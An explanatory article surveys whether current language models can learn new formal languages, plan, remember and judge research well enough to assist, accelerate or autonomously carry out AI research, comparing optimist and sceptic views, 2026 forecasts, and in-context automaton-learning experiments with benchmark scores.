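# Do current large language models have the skills for rapid self-improvement and research assistance?

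## What self-improvement and research assistance demand of a model

A large language model is a computer program that takes text, such as a question, an instruction or unfinished code, and generates a likely continuation one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Several leading AI companies report that such models now write most of their new code, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the policy institute RAND. Because AI research consists largely of code and experiments, the companies have also begun to use models to develop the next models. Taken far enough, this would become recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a better one that is also better at building the next. Researchers disagree about whether current models have the skills for that or only for helping people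 do research. Much of the disagreement concerns how models learn and how little they retain.

### Weights, context and memory

Developers build language models by deep learning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes this as learning from examples instead of hand-written instructions. Text passes through layers of connected nodes, and each connection has a strength, called a weight. During training, an algorithm compares the network's prediction of the next token with the actual next token, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the network can handle grammar, facts and programming conventions. A second stage, post-training, adjusts the weights further, for instance by rewarding correct answers to math problems. Developing a leading system from scratch costs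 hundreds of millions of dollars.

A model's weights stay fixed after its developer releases it, so only the context changes during use. The context window is the text the model can take into account at one time, including instructions, examples, documents and its own earlier output. The model uses the context and the weights to compute the probability of each possible next token, written P(next token | context; weights).

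A model can still learn a good deal within its context window. Suppose the window contains a rule for an invented symbol, "a @ b means twice a, plus b", with the example 3 @ 4 = 10. Asked for 5 @ 1, a model can answer 11, although no training text used the symbol in this way. This is in-context learning, in which a model does a new task from examples or instructions in its context window with no change to its weights. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a 2026 analysis of catastrophic AI risk, concludes that responsiveness alone is weak evidence of learning, giving the example of a thermostat, which responds to every change of temperature while its control rule stays the same. A new session with an empty window starts without the rule for @, so to keep it, someone must store it outside the model and put it back into the next window, or train the weights on it.

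The notation is a fragment of a formal language, which is a set of strings defined by exact rules. A textbook example is the set of strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, so ab and aabb belong to it but aab does not. Programming languages and systems of logic also give their strings exact meanings, as "twice a, plus b" does for @.

A model by itself only outputs text. An agent is a model run in a loop in which it takes actions and sees the results. For example, an agent fixing a faulty program runs the tests, reads the error message, edits a line and runs the tests again. The scaffold is the software around the model that executes these actions and supplies tools, files and further attempts. If the scaffold saves a note that the program miscounts leap years and loads it the next morning, the agent can use a lesson that isn't stored in the model's weights. Claims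 about whether "AI learns" therefore depend on whether one counts the scaffold as part of the AI. For practical purposes, the same paper recommends assessing the complete system, including its memory, tools and permissions.

### Good's argument and what people now mean by the term

The British mathematician I. J. Good suggested in a 1959 lecture that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. People usually cite the version in his 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that human intelligence would be left far behind. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that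 the argument relies on an unstated repetition, in which the first system builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on.

The argument depends mostly on its definition of a machine that beats people at everything, which includes machine design. It doesn't cover a system that is excellent at some research tasks and poor at others, which fairly describes current models. It also doesn't establish whether each improvement is large enough to keep the process going.

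Economists' growth models give that second gap a precise form. Ord takes A as the efficiency with which AI turns computing power into research labour, so that labour L equals computing power C times A. A standard model of how ideas accumulate then gives

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

where δ is the productivity of each researcher, λ (at most 1) allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, and β (above 0) allows for ideas getting harder to find. Substituting L = CA and holding C constant makes the rate of progress proportional to A^r, with r = 1 + λ − β. If r equals 1, growth is exponential. If r exceeds 1, which happens when λ is larger than β, growth outruns every exponential. The model assumes that AI supplies all the labour. Ord also shows that progress can approach a vertical asymptote only if the time for one pass around the loop falls rapidly towards zero, so a training run of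 fixed length would rule it out. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) weighs similar forces against each other, the gain from better AI and the growing difficulty of research, and counts laboratories, human researchers and computing equipment as parts of the system that improves.

Ord credits the phrase "recursive self-improvement" to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2001. Yudkowsky imagined a "seed AI" that would set off an intelligence explosion, as Salvaggio (2026) recounts in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The phrase is now used much more loosely. Ord applies it even where humans do almost all the work. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserves it for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet". OpenAI's job advertisement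 for its Recursive Self-Improvement team describes building systems that first accelerate research and ultimately conduct it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "self" in a purely structural sense, so a model that builds a separate, better model qualifies even if it never changes its own weights.

### Assistance, acceleration and succession without people

People use these terms so loosely that they can easily take evidence for a modest claim as evidence for a dramatic one. The modest claim is that a model assists human researchers by doing parts of the work, while a person chooses the problem and checks the result. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) calls such a system a "research intern". People direct it and give it clearly specified tasks, some of which would take an experienced researcher several days. OpenAI had set this as a goal and reports reaching it in September 2026.

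Research acceleration is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up AI research as a whole, with humans still taking part. Good assistance may not speed up research much, because the work that AI doesn't make faster limits the total gain. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s), which is known as Amdahl's law. Speeding up 80% of the work tenfold makes the whole about 3.6 times faster, and even infinite speed on that 80% would make it only five times faster. Anthropic encountered this limit when models produced more code and human review of the code became the bottleneck. How large the factor is at present is a separate measurement question, and the answer is much disputed.

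The strongest claim is that a system designs its successor without people. Sarma and colleagues found no disclosed system that does this or sets its own research agenda. Building a model is much easier than building a better one. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes asking an AI system, as an ordinary user, to train a language model from scratch. One prompt with no technical detail was enough, and the system improved the model somewhat when asked. As expected with an ordinary user's limited computing power, the model was far weaker than the system that made it. The trial is good evidence that AI can carry out many of the steps, but it doesn't establish whether AI can find the improvements that a stronger successor would need.

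Some researchers also require that a system improve the process that produces its improvements. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) uses "recursion" to mean applying the research process to itself. An agent that only makes training cheaper doesn't meet this condition, because it has improved a product and not the process that found the improvement. Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, likewise hold that repeated optimisation is not enough, since a gain must strengthen the capacity to produce later gains. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, goes further in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, requiring that the system also enhance its own hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. That seems too strict as a definition, because software alone could improve for some time on existing chips,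 but the need for better hardware or real-world testing might eventually stall the process.

The boundaries are gradual in practice. Conitzer recounts a workshop in October 2026 at which participants soon had to ask whether a process counts as recursive self-improvement if people only supply hardware or approve proposed steps. Approval may mean little once the approvers can no longer follow the reasons. The research group Epoch AI rates individual research tasks on a scale from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 ("autonomous"), where 2 means the AI "assists" and 4 means it "leads". At level 4, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises and corrects it. Anthropic used nearly the same words in September 2026 when it announced that Claude leads 26% of its model research and development, as the Los Angeles Times reported. That figure describes extensive assistance,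 with people still in charge of the tasks it covers.

### One turn of the research cycle

Epoch AI's scale is part of *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which lists more than sixty AI research tasks, much as the American O\*NET database lists the tasks of ordinary occupations. It groups them into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Researchers Epoch AI interviewed in 2024 described a simpler loop of hypothesis, experiment and result, in which they form hypotheses quickly and spend most of their time on implementation.

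In a hypothetical example of the research loop, a team notices that a small language model adds short numbers correctly but fails on long ones. Someone suggests that the model receives digits in irregular chunks, so the columns do not line up. To test this, the team writes code that feeds in one digit at a time, trains two otherwise identical models, and gives both the same sums. The single-digit model does better on numbers of up to ten digits, the longest in its training data, but fails at twelve. The chunks therefore explain only part of the failure. Perhaps the model also loses track of each digit's position. The team must now decide whether that question deserves another month or whether addition was a distraction.

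Almost every step calls on a different skill. The experiment code will use in-house libraries and configuration formats that appear in no public text, so the model has to learn a new formalism. It may also have to extend the formalism if describing the suspected fault in digit positions requires a new measure. In the @ notation, a small extension would be to define a @@ b as a @ (a @ b) and work out that it equals 4a + b. The question has no published answer, so the model has to work on an unfamiliar problem. It has to remember the failure at twelve digits weeks later, many context windows on. It has to plan, which means running a small experiment first when the result could make a large one unnecessary. The most advanced planning requires research judgement, which means choosing what to study, which idea to pursue and which result matters when no quick test gives the answer. The model also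 has to learn from results, which means changing course when the evidence goes against the hypothesis instead of trying small variations of it.

These skills depend on one another. OpenAI notes that a failure at any part of the process can constrain the entire loop. If each of the five steps after the first question succeeds 90% of the time and nobody catches the errors, one pass through the loop succeeds only 59% of the time. A human colleague who catches errors lowers the standard a model must meet, which is why that standard differs so much across the three cases.

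| Skill | Assisting researchers | Speeding up AI research | Designing a successor without people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning a new formalism | Enough for the task at hand; a person can explain | Across many internal tools, with little explanation | Needed throughout, including for notations that earlier systems created |
| Extending a formalism | Useful | Needed where people would otherwise become the bottleneck | Essential |
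| Solving unfamiliar problems | Parts of a problem that a person has chosen | Often enough to shorten whole projects | Essential, with no one to rescue a failed attempt |
| Remembering | The user's own notes can suffice | Reliable records shared between sessions | Lessons must last for the whole project and reach the successor |
| Planning and research judgement | Steps towards a given goal | Long projects; people can still set the direction | The whole programme, including what to study and when to stop |
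| Learning from results | A person can interpret them | Within a series of experiments | Across generations, including lessons about how to do research |

The middle column is the most debatable. Anthropic maintains that research would keep accelerating even if Claude never developed good research judgement, because people could spend nearly all their time setting direction. If that is right, a missing skill could prevent a model from building its successor without people but still allow very fast progress with their help.

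### Why invented languages make a good test

All of these skills are hard to measure because the training data is so broad. A model may answer correctly by reasoning or because its training text contained a near-copy of the problem, and outsiders usually cannot tell which. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that a task can be new to the user and still closely resemble training material.

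An invented formal language removes much of this doubt. An experimenter can make up the rules after the model's training has ended, so the model cannot have memorised the answers. Software can also mark the answers right or wrong. A parser accepts or rejects each string, and an interpreter runs the model's program and compares the output with the correct one. The experimenter can make the language harder by adding rules or nesting them more deeply. The same language can also test several skills in turn. A model might first infer the rules from example strings, then write programs from a manual, then add a construct the manual lacks. A fresh session afterwards would show what the scaffold had preserved.

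A language with invented rules can still be familiar. Python with its keywords renamed mostly requires translation, and even @ is school arithmetic under another symbol. A demanding test needs rules that are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything common in the training data, though this is a matter of degree.

Automatic marking also has a drawback. Salvaggio observes that developers now use automatically verifiable answers to train models, which has made the models especially strong at work a program can grade, but argues that this strength may not extend to the other abilities self-improvement would require. In the addition example, a program can verify that the code runs and that the model fails at twelve digits, but not whether the team should spend another month on the problem.

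## Three views of what present models can and cannot do

Almost everyone in this debate agrees that language models write good code and that they lose what they learned in a session once it ends. People disagree about how much the loss matters. Some researchers, including several at Anthropic, expect notes, tools and further training to make up for it. Others think it shows that the models lack a basic part of intelligence. Some sceptics consider the question secondary, because they expect self-improvement to slow down for other reasons, however well models learn.

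### Filling the gaps with tools and training

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems". Continual learning means acquiring lasting knowledge and skill from experience after the main training has ended. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that it would be solved in a satisfying way during 2026. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports both remarks and says they left some observers wondering whether Anthropic knew something the rest of the field did not.

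Those were predictions without much argument attached. The reasoning behind them is scattered across interviews with Douglas and the work of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. Put together, it goes like this:

1. Models already learn within a session, respond to corrections and often notice when an approach is failing.
2. Notes, searchable files and long context windows can carry much of this into later sessions, and developers can periodically train more of it into the weights.
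3. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely, can bring a model to expert level wherever the feedback is clear.
4. Much of AI research gives clear feedback, because an experiment shows whether a change made a model better or cheaper to train.
5. Models can therefore become excellent AI researchers before they can learn as flexibly as people do.
6. Once they do most of the research, they will find better ways for models to learn, and the remaining gaps will close quickly.

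Douglas made the claim about reinforcement learning in 2025, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *How Does Claude 4 Think?* that the method could produce expert reliability and performance "given the right feedback loop". He cautioned that researchers had so far demonstrated this conclusively only in competitive programming and mathematics, and that agents had yet to prove themselves on long tasks.

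Optimists expect the same method to work for long tasks too. As the Dwarkesh Podcast site summarises their case, enough training on difficult, open-ended work would produce general skills, such as making progress for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. They point to language processing, where researchers once listed many "fundamental" problems that more computing power later solved. Models need roughly a million times as much data as people to learn something in training, but this inefficiency may not matter much in practice because a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions.

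In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion that Patel hosted in November, AI Futures Project leader Daniel Kokotajlo said that limitations such as the need for so much data will "melt away relatively quickly" once AI has fully automated AI research. His argument requires AI to automate research before these limitations are overcome, which is possible only if research doesn't require the kind of learning that models lack.

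In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. All of the forecasters think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

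Lifland and colleagues' biggest reason was a report in which the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and attributed most of the increase to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had estimated less than a 4% chance of this by November, even with the most aggressive version of their model. They then estimated in several ways when the superhuman researcher would arrive. "Research taste" in the table is roughly what others call research judgement, and the capability index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks.

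| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how far AI multiplies their labour | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much research AI handles at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up that comes with each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
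| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which assumes runaway progress from software alone | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only the runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them draw on information from Anthropic, so an error there would affect them together, and Davidson's model assumes the runaway progress that sceptics dispute. The estimates from research taste, staff reports and Anthropic's automation figures could also understate progress, because they leave out any further acceleration as AI takes over more of the work. The full model's date moves later if the runs must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026.

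Lifland and colleagues published quickly and acknowledge their modelling may contain errors, but they doubt any would overturn the main conclusion. Outsiders cannot check the most important input because Anthropic redacted the key evidence in METR's report (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, who has long taken such forecasts seriously, wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not.

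### The missing ability to learn on the job

Patel reached a much more sceptical conclusion in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that can do most of the work people do. Patel had spent perhaps a hundred hours or more building small language-model tools for his own work, to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. These are short, text-only tasks that ought to suit a language model, but he rated the models five out of ten at them. He was more troubled that they stayed at five while his human editors kept getting better.

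Patel's best-known example compares each new session with a language model to a new saxophone student who is given a page of notes. A child normally learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. Patel imagines instead that a student makes one attempt and has to leave at the first mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and a new student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. When that student fails too, the teacher improves the notes for the next one. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became.

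Patel's argument runs as follows:

1. People are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise.
2. A model can do some of this during a session but loses it afterwards.
3. Written notes keep only what someone has managed to put into words, and a lot of what a worker learns never gets that far.
4. Training a model in each skill separately means designing exercises and a way to mark them, which isn't practical for the countless small habits of a particular job.
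5. So a model doesn't grow into a job, however capable it is on the first day.
6. Until developers find a way for models to learn as they work, models will do many tasks but take over few whole jobs.

Patel had seen models lose what they learned while working with him. When he wrote essays with one, its first suggestions were bad, but they became good after he rewrote a paragraph and showed it the result. By the next session, the model had lost its grasp of his style. He also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which compresses a long session into a summary. Afterwards it would often undo a hard-won improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it.

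The Claude Code summary is weak support for the argument, because a better note would have included the reason. The saxophone is a stronger example because no note could teach someone to play it, but playing an instrument is a physical skill, and most AI research consists of text and code. The argument therefore depends largely on whether notes can convey research judgement.

In his reply to the essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputed the claim that training differs in kind from human learning. He suggested that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. Models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each attempt, but Greenblatt considered both weaknesses matters of degree and thought they were shrinking. He expected AI to fully automate AI research before it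 matched the best human learners. Patel had already considered a model that sets its own exercises and trains on them, but thought it would be very hard to build.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) added an argument based on how AI companies spend their money. They were paying suppliers to build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this approach would be pointless if a human-like learner were close. The spending suggests that the companies don't expect one soon, but a company might well pay for such training because it brings in customers now, whatever it expects to happen in two years.

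Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel that the lack of continual learning is a major obstacle. He also told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are much worse at applying what they have learned to new cases. If Sutskever is right, a perfect memory wouldn't be enough, because a model could still learn too little from each lesson it remembered.

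Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue for the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it is always approximate and has to keep changing. A model with fixed weights can't keep revising its picture, however much it learned in training. Sutton thinks language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. In the 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, he and David Silver, who led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, argued that AI has nearly reached the limits of learning from human data and that the next advances will come from agents that learn by interacting with the world.

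Sutton is pessimistic about today's models, but he calls catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model trains on new material, "totally curable". Patel thought an AI that learned on the job might become superintelligent without any further advance in algorithms, because its copies could work in every profession and pool what they learned. In June 2025 he gave even odds that AI would learn white-collar work as easily as a person by 2032. Kokotajlo, replying to the essay, gave the same odds for the end of 2028. He thought automated programmers would speed up the necessary research.

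### Improvement that loses force

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has never put much weight on continual learning. He called it the ultimate "nerd snipe" for AI researchers, meaning a puzzle that distracts clever people, and said that larger systems would end up with something indistinguishable from human learning anyway. His doubts about rapid self-improvement have other grounds. He set them out in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay that Lambert also released as a podcast on 22 March 2026. "Lossy" is a term from data compression, where a lossy method discards some of the original. With a point about hardware from Peter Bentley, the London computer scientist who doubts that AI can build itself, the case is:

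1. For self-improvement to run away, models must be able to keep producing successors, each round must bring a larger gain than the last, and the process must not lose efficiency along the way.
2. Agents are good at improving a single score, but a leading model has to do well on many measures at once, and a better score doesn't always make a model more useful.
3. Copies of the same model tend to have the same ideas, so each additional copy contributes less.
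4. People decide which projects get computing power, and they are unlikely to leave billions of dollars' worth of it to agents working alone.
5. The more complex AI systems become, the harder they are to improve.
6. Better software eventually requires better hardware and extensive testing in the real world, which software alone cannot provide.
7. Self-improvement is therefore real, but it loses some force in each round, and progress looks more like a straight line than an exponential.

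Lambert's evidence for the gap between scores and usefulness comes from his own field, post-training. He estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty is in getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities. He also recalls that AutoML, a set of methods for finding network designs and settings automatically, caused excitement during his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, but never changed his job. He expects language models to do more than AutoML did, but not enough to replace top researchers soon.

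Lambert argues that adding more agents helps a researcher only up to a point. Moving from writing code by hand to supervising three or four agents is a huge gain. Some people might get more out of thirty or forty, but very few could think of three or four hundred worthwhile tasks every day. A model could do the supervising instead, though he expects it would soon run into the same difficulty. He thinks the intuition of the best few researchers and the time experiments take will ultimately limit progress.

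Lambert's point about complexity goes back to Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, who wrote of a "complexity brake" that makes further progress harder as scientists understand intelligence better. Human control over computing power seems the weakest of the obstacles, and Lambert himself says it isn't a substantial one.

These obstacles don't by themselves rule out runaway progress. Lambert gives reasons to expect that work will be duplicated and that ideas will get harder to find, but his essay doesn't measure either loss, and in Ord's growth model progress can still run away unless these two losses are large. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist Naam estimated in September 2026 that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

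The prediction of a straight line also depends on what one plots. If each extra point on a benchmark takes a fixed multiple of the research effort that the previous point took, a straight line on that benchmark corresponds to exponential growth in effort. Lambert and an optimist could therefore both read the same chart as support for their views.

Bentley is blunter, telling Live Science that the idea of AI starting to produce better and better AIs by itself is "nonsense". He pointed out that self-improving programs have existed for decades. Evolutionary computation, for example, makes random changes to a population of candidate solutions and keeps the best. Bentley thinks it is much harder to get AI to do the research for a more powerful successor without relying on human experts or on computing equipment that people build and run. This history is a good reason not to treat every self-improving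 program as the start of an intelligence explosion, but it is a weaker guide to what will happen, because those older programs couldn't read a research paper or write the code for an experiment.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is also sceptical, but more moderately. His discussion with Kokotajlo focused on the "software-only singularity", in which better AI makes ever faster progress with fixed computing power and roughly fixed data. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Both think even a 10–20% chance justifies serious planning.

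### Who changed position during 2026

Patel changed his view the most. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, in June 2026, Patel (2026) still doubted that models had become much better at learning from limited data, and thought developers had mostly given them more and better data. Earlier that year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November he expected superintelligence by 2030, possibly in 2027, and thought AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years or even a couple of months.

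On 24 November, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) repeated his view that models still lack basic learning abilities, and said that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't be his video editor. But he no longer assumes that AI must learn like an employee before it can automate AI research. A model that is unusually good at AI research could produce successors that are better at everything else.

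His main reason, set out in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), is the sudden success of AI in mathematics. Critics note that AI has mostly settled well-defined questions and has seldom found deep new ones. Patel thinks this matters less in AI research, where companies care whether a method works and need little theory. He cites Douglas's argument that someone could have invented the transformer, the network design behind current language models, two years before it appeared in 2017. Researchers already had important parts of it, and models are good at patiently trying combinations of known ideas.

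A reader, Cindy Wu, objected that improving a score is easy and that most of the work is defining one that captures real progress and that a model can't cheat. Patel replied that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also described a study he ran with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, comparing training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, and most of the improvement in data came from filtering and from synthetic text, which ordinary machine-learning researchers can produce. Sutton and Javed, however, consider synthetic data "a big mistake". Lambert (2026) shares Wu's concern, at least about benchmarks, and wrote in October that raising a score is easy compared with knowing which score to raise.

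The AI Futures Project moved nearly as far as Patel, mostly within a few months. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In June 2025 he had expected a similar coding milestone in early 2028, so his date slipped by more than a year before it came forward again. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The large change came in November, when Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher went from about 2030 to 2027. Forecasts that change this much with new evidence may be reasonable, but any single one deserves limited confidence.

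Lambert's overall view has hardly changed. In October's *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) agreed that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run large numbers of AI chips. He expects this to make experiments much easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature". He seems less relaxed about continual learning than he was, since *Lossy self-improvement* lists it among the advances that may need a new approach.

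Amodei has turned his public attention to the speed of development. In *AI #197*, thezvi reports that in late November 2026 Amodei published the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that sets out what he wants from AI legislation. At the start of December, there were still a few weeks left for Douglas's prediction of a satisfying solution to continual learning to come true. Patel plainly didn't think anyone had found one.

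### Where the views part

Both optimists and sceptics expect models to keep getting better at programming and at tasks a computer can check. They disagree on these points:

1. How much of a researcher's skill can go into notes, files and occasional retraining, and how much exists only as practice.
2. Whether training on checkable tasks also improves research judgement, or mostly improves performance on similar tasks.
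3. How much of AI research is checkable in the first place, given that someone has to choose what to measure.
4. Whether human-like learning must come before automated research, as Patel used to assume, or will come out of it, as Kokotajlo expects.
5. How quickly the benefit of additional agents runs out.
6. Whether human decisions, chips and real-world testing would slow progress a little or bring it close to a halt.

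The three views lead to different predictions, shown in the table below. The dates and overall trends come from the people who hold the views, and the rest follows from their reasoning.

| | Tools and training are enough | Learning on the job is essential | Improvement loses force |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent returns to an invented language after a week, with only its notes | It works almost as well as before | It remembers the written rules but has lost the fluency it gained through practice | No distinct prediction |
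| A model works in the same job for six months | It improves steadily as its notes and tools improve | It soon stops improving, until a new learning method brings a sudden jump | It becomes a valuable assistant, and people still set priorities |
| A company runs ten times as many research agents | Research speeds up considerably | The agents repeat mistakes that a person would have learned to avoid | The agents duplicate one another's work, and the gain is small |
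| AI progress as a whole up to 2028 | It accelerates, with a superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 | Narrow skills advance quickly while general ability lags behind | It stays fast but fairly steady |

Patel now expects AI research to accelerate sharply even though models still can't learn an ordinary job, a position that doesn't fit any one of the three views. If he is right, the first AI system to match the best human AI researchers may still be bad at editing video.

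## Inferring the rules of a formal language from example strings

One easy, small-scale test of whether models can learn from experience uses an invented language. A researcher shows a model some strings that belong to the language and checks whether it can continue a new string correctly. Models have done surprisingly badly at this, often worse than programs a few lines long. Researchers disagree about whether the low scores mean that models don't really learn in context.

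### Automata and grammars

A finite automaton is an idealised machine that reads a string one letter at a time and then accepts or rejects it. It consists of an alphabet Σ, a finite set of states S, a start state, a set of accepting states and a transition function T: S × Σ → S, which gives the next state for each state and letter. The automaton accepts a string if it is in an accepting state after reading the last letter. A regular language is one that a finite automaton can recognise.

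The strings over a and b that contain an even number of b's form a formal language. A machine for this language needs two states, Even and Odd. It starts in Even, which is also the only accepting state. An a leaves the state unchanged and a b switches it. On abba the machine moves through Even, Odd, Even and Even, and accepts. On ab it ends in Odd and rejects. Two states are enough for a string of any length because the machine only keeps track of whether the number of b's so far is even.

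No finite automaton can recognise the language of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, because it would need a separate state for every possible number of a's. A context-free grammar can describe this language with two rules, S → ab and S → aSb. Each rule in such a grammar replaces one symbol with a sequence of symbols, regardless of the symbols around it. Applying S → aSb twice and then S → ab gives aSb, aaSbb and finally aaabbb. Brackets in computer programs nest in the same way, and context-free grammars capture much of the structure of programming languages.

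### A rule worked out by hand

Suppose a learner sees the strings aa, abba, bab and bbabb, and knows that they all belong to the language. The rule could be that a string must have an even number of b's, that it must read the same backwards, or that any string of a's and b's belongs. Learning that abb also belongs would rule out the second rule, but only a string known not to belong, such as ab, would strictly rule out the third.

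Random examples can still be strong evidence for a rule without any rejected strings. Half of all ten-letter strings over a and b have an even number of b's. If every such string belonged to the language, thirty random examples would all have an even number of b's only about once in a billion tries (2³⁰). Thirty examples are therefore plenty of evidence if the learner thinks to check whether the number of b's is even.

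The task becomes much easier if each letter is followed by a mark, 1 if the machine would accept the string so far and 0 if not. Someone who knows that the machine has two states and starts in the only accepting one can work out the whole rule from the marked string a1b0a0b1. The marks show which state the machine is in after each letter, and the four letters cover every combination of state and letter.

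A simple learner could instead count short sequences. An n-gram model predicts the next symbol by finding earlier occurrences of the previous n − 1 symbols and choosing what usually followed them. Given the unfinished ten-letter string aabbabaab, a 4-gram model takes the last three letters, aab, finds them at the start followed by b, and predicts b. The string already has an even number of b's (four), so the correct letter is a. More data wouldn't help, because short sequences are exactly as common in this language as in random strings. Any nine letters can begin a string, since the tenth can always make the number of b's even.

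With marks, the same method works perfectly because the last mark and the new letter determine the next mark. It becomes unreliable again when two states share a mark. For example, if a, b and c stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the machine accepts a string when its letters add up to a multiple of three, a mark of 0 means a remainder of either 1 or 2. If the next letter is b, the machine rejects when the remainder was 1 and accepts when it was 2, so the learner has to work out a state that the last mark doesn't show.

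### Attention heads that match sequences

Some neural networks learn regular languages in context, and researchers have a fairly good idea how. For *In-Context Language Learning* (2024), Akyürek, Wang and colleagues built a dataset of strings from randomly generated automata. They trained small networks on some of the automata and tested them on others, so a network had to infer each new language from the strings in its context. Transformers clearly outperformed recurrent networks, which keep a running summary as they read, and convolutional networks, which apply filters along the text.

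The difference seems to come from attention, the part of a transformer that draws on information from earlier tokens. Akyürek and colleagues found "n-gram heads", attention components that match the last few tokens with earlier occurrences and use what came next. An n-gram model with some smoothing predicted the transformers' output well. Building such heads into recurrent and convolutional networks improved their results on the invented languages. On ordinary text, adding the heads also lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token, by up to 6.7% in models with 340 million weights.

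These networks were trained specifically for this kind of task, so we can't infer from their success how a general-purpose model handles a new language. But the mechanism suggests a likely weakness, because matching short sequences fails on unmarked strings with an even number of b's.

### Random three-state machines

Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025), in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, tested general-purpose models on about the simplest languages that still have a hidden state. They randomly drew automata with three states and three letters, of which only 78,786 exist. In one task, the model received 30 accepted strings of ten letters each and had to complete a new five-letter beginning so that the automaton would accept it. In the other, it received a single 30-letter string with marks and had to supply the last mark.

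Each score below is the percentage of questions a model answered correctly with whichever of two prompts worked better for it. Neither prompt contained any hint that an automaton had produced the strings.

| Method | Completing a string | Predicting a mark |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search of all three-state machines | 100.0 | 96.4 |
| 6-gram model | 91.7 | 93.5 |
| 4-gram model | 89.6 | 91.1 |
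| 3-gram model | 87.0 | 87.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.8 | 86.9 |
| o3-mini | 81.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5 | 77.9 | 83.6 |
| GPT-4o | 74.8 | 83.7 |
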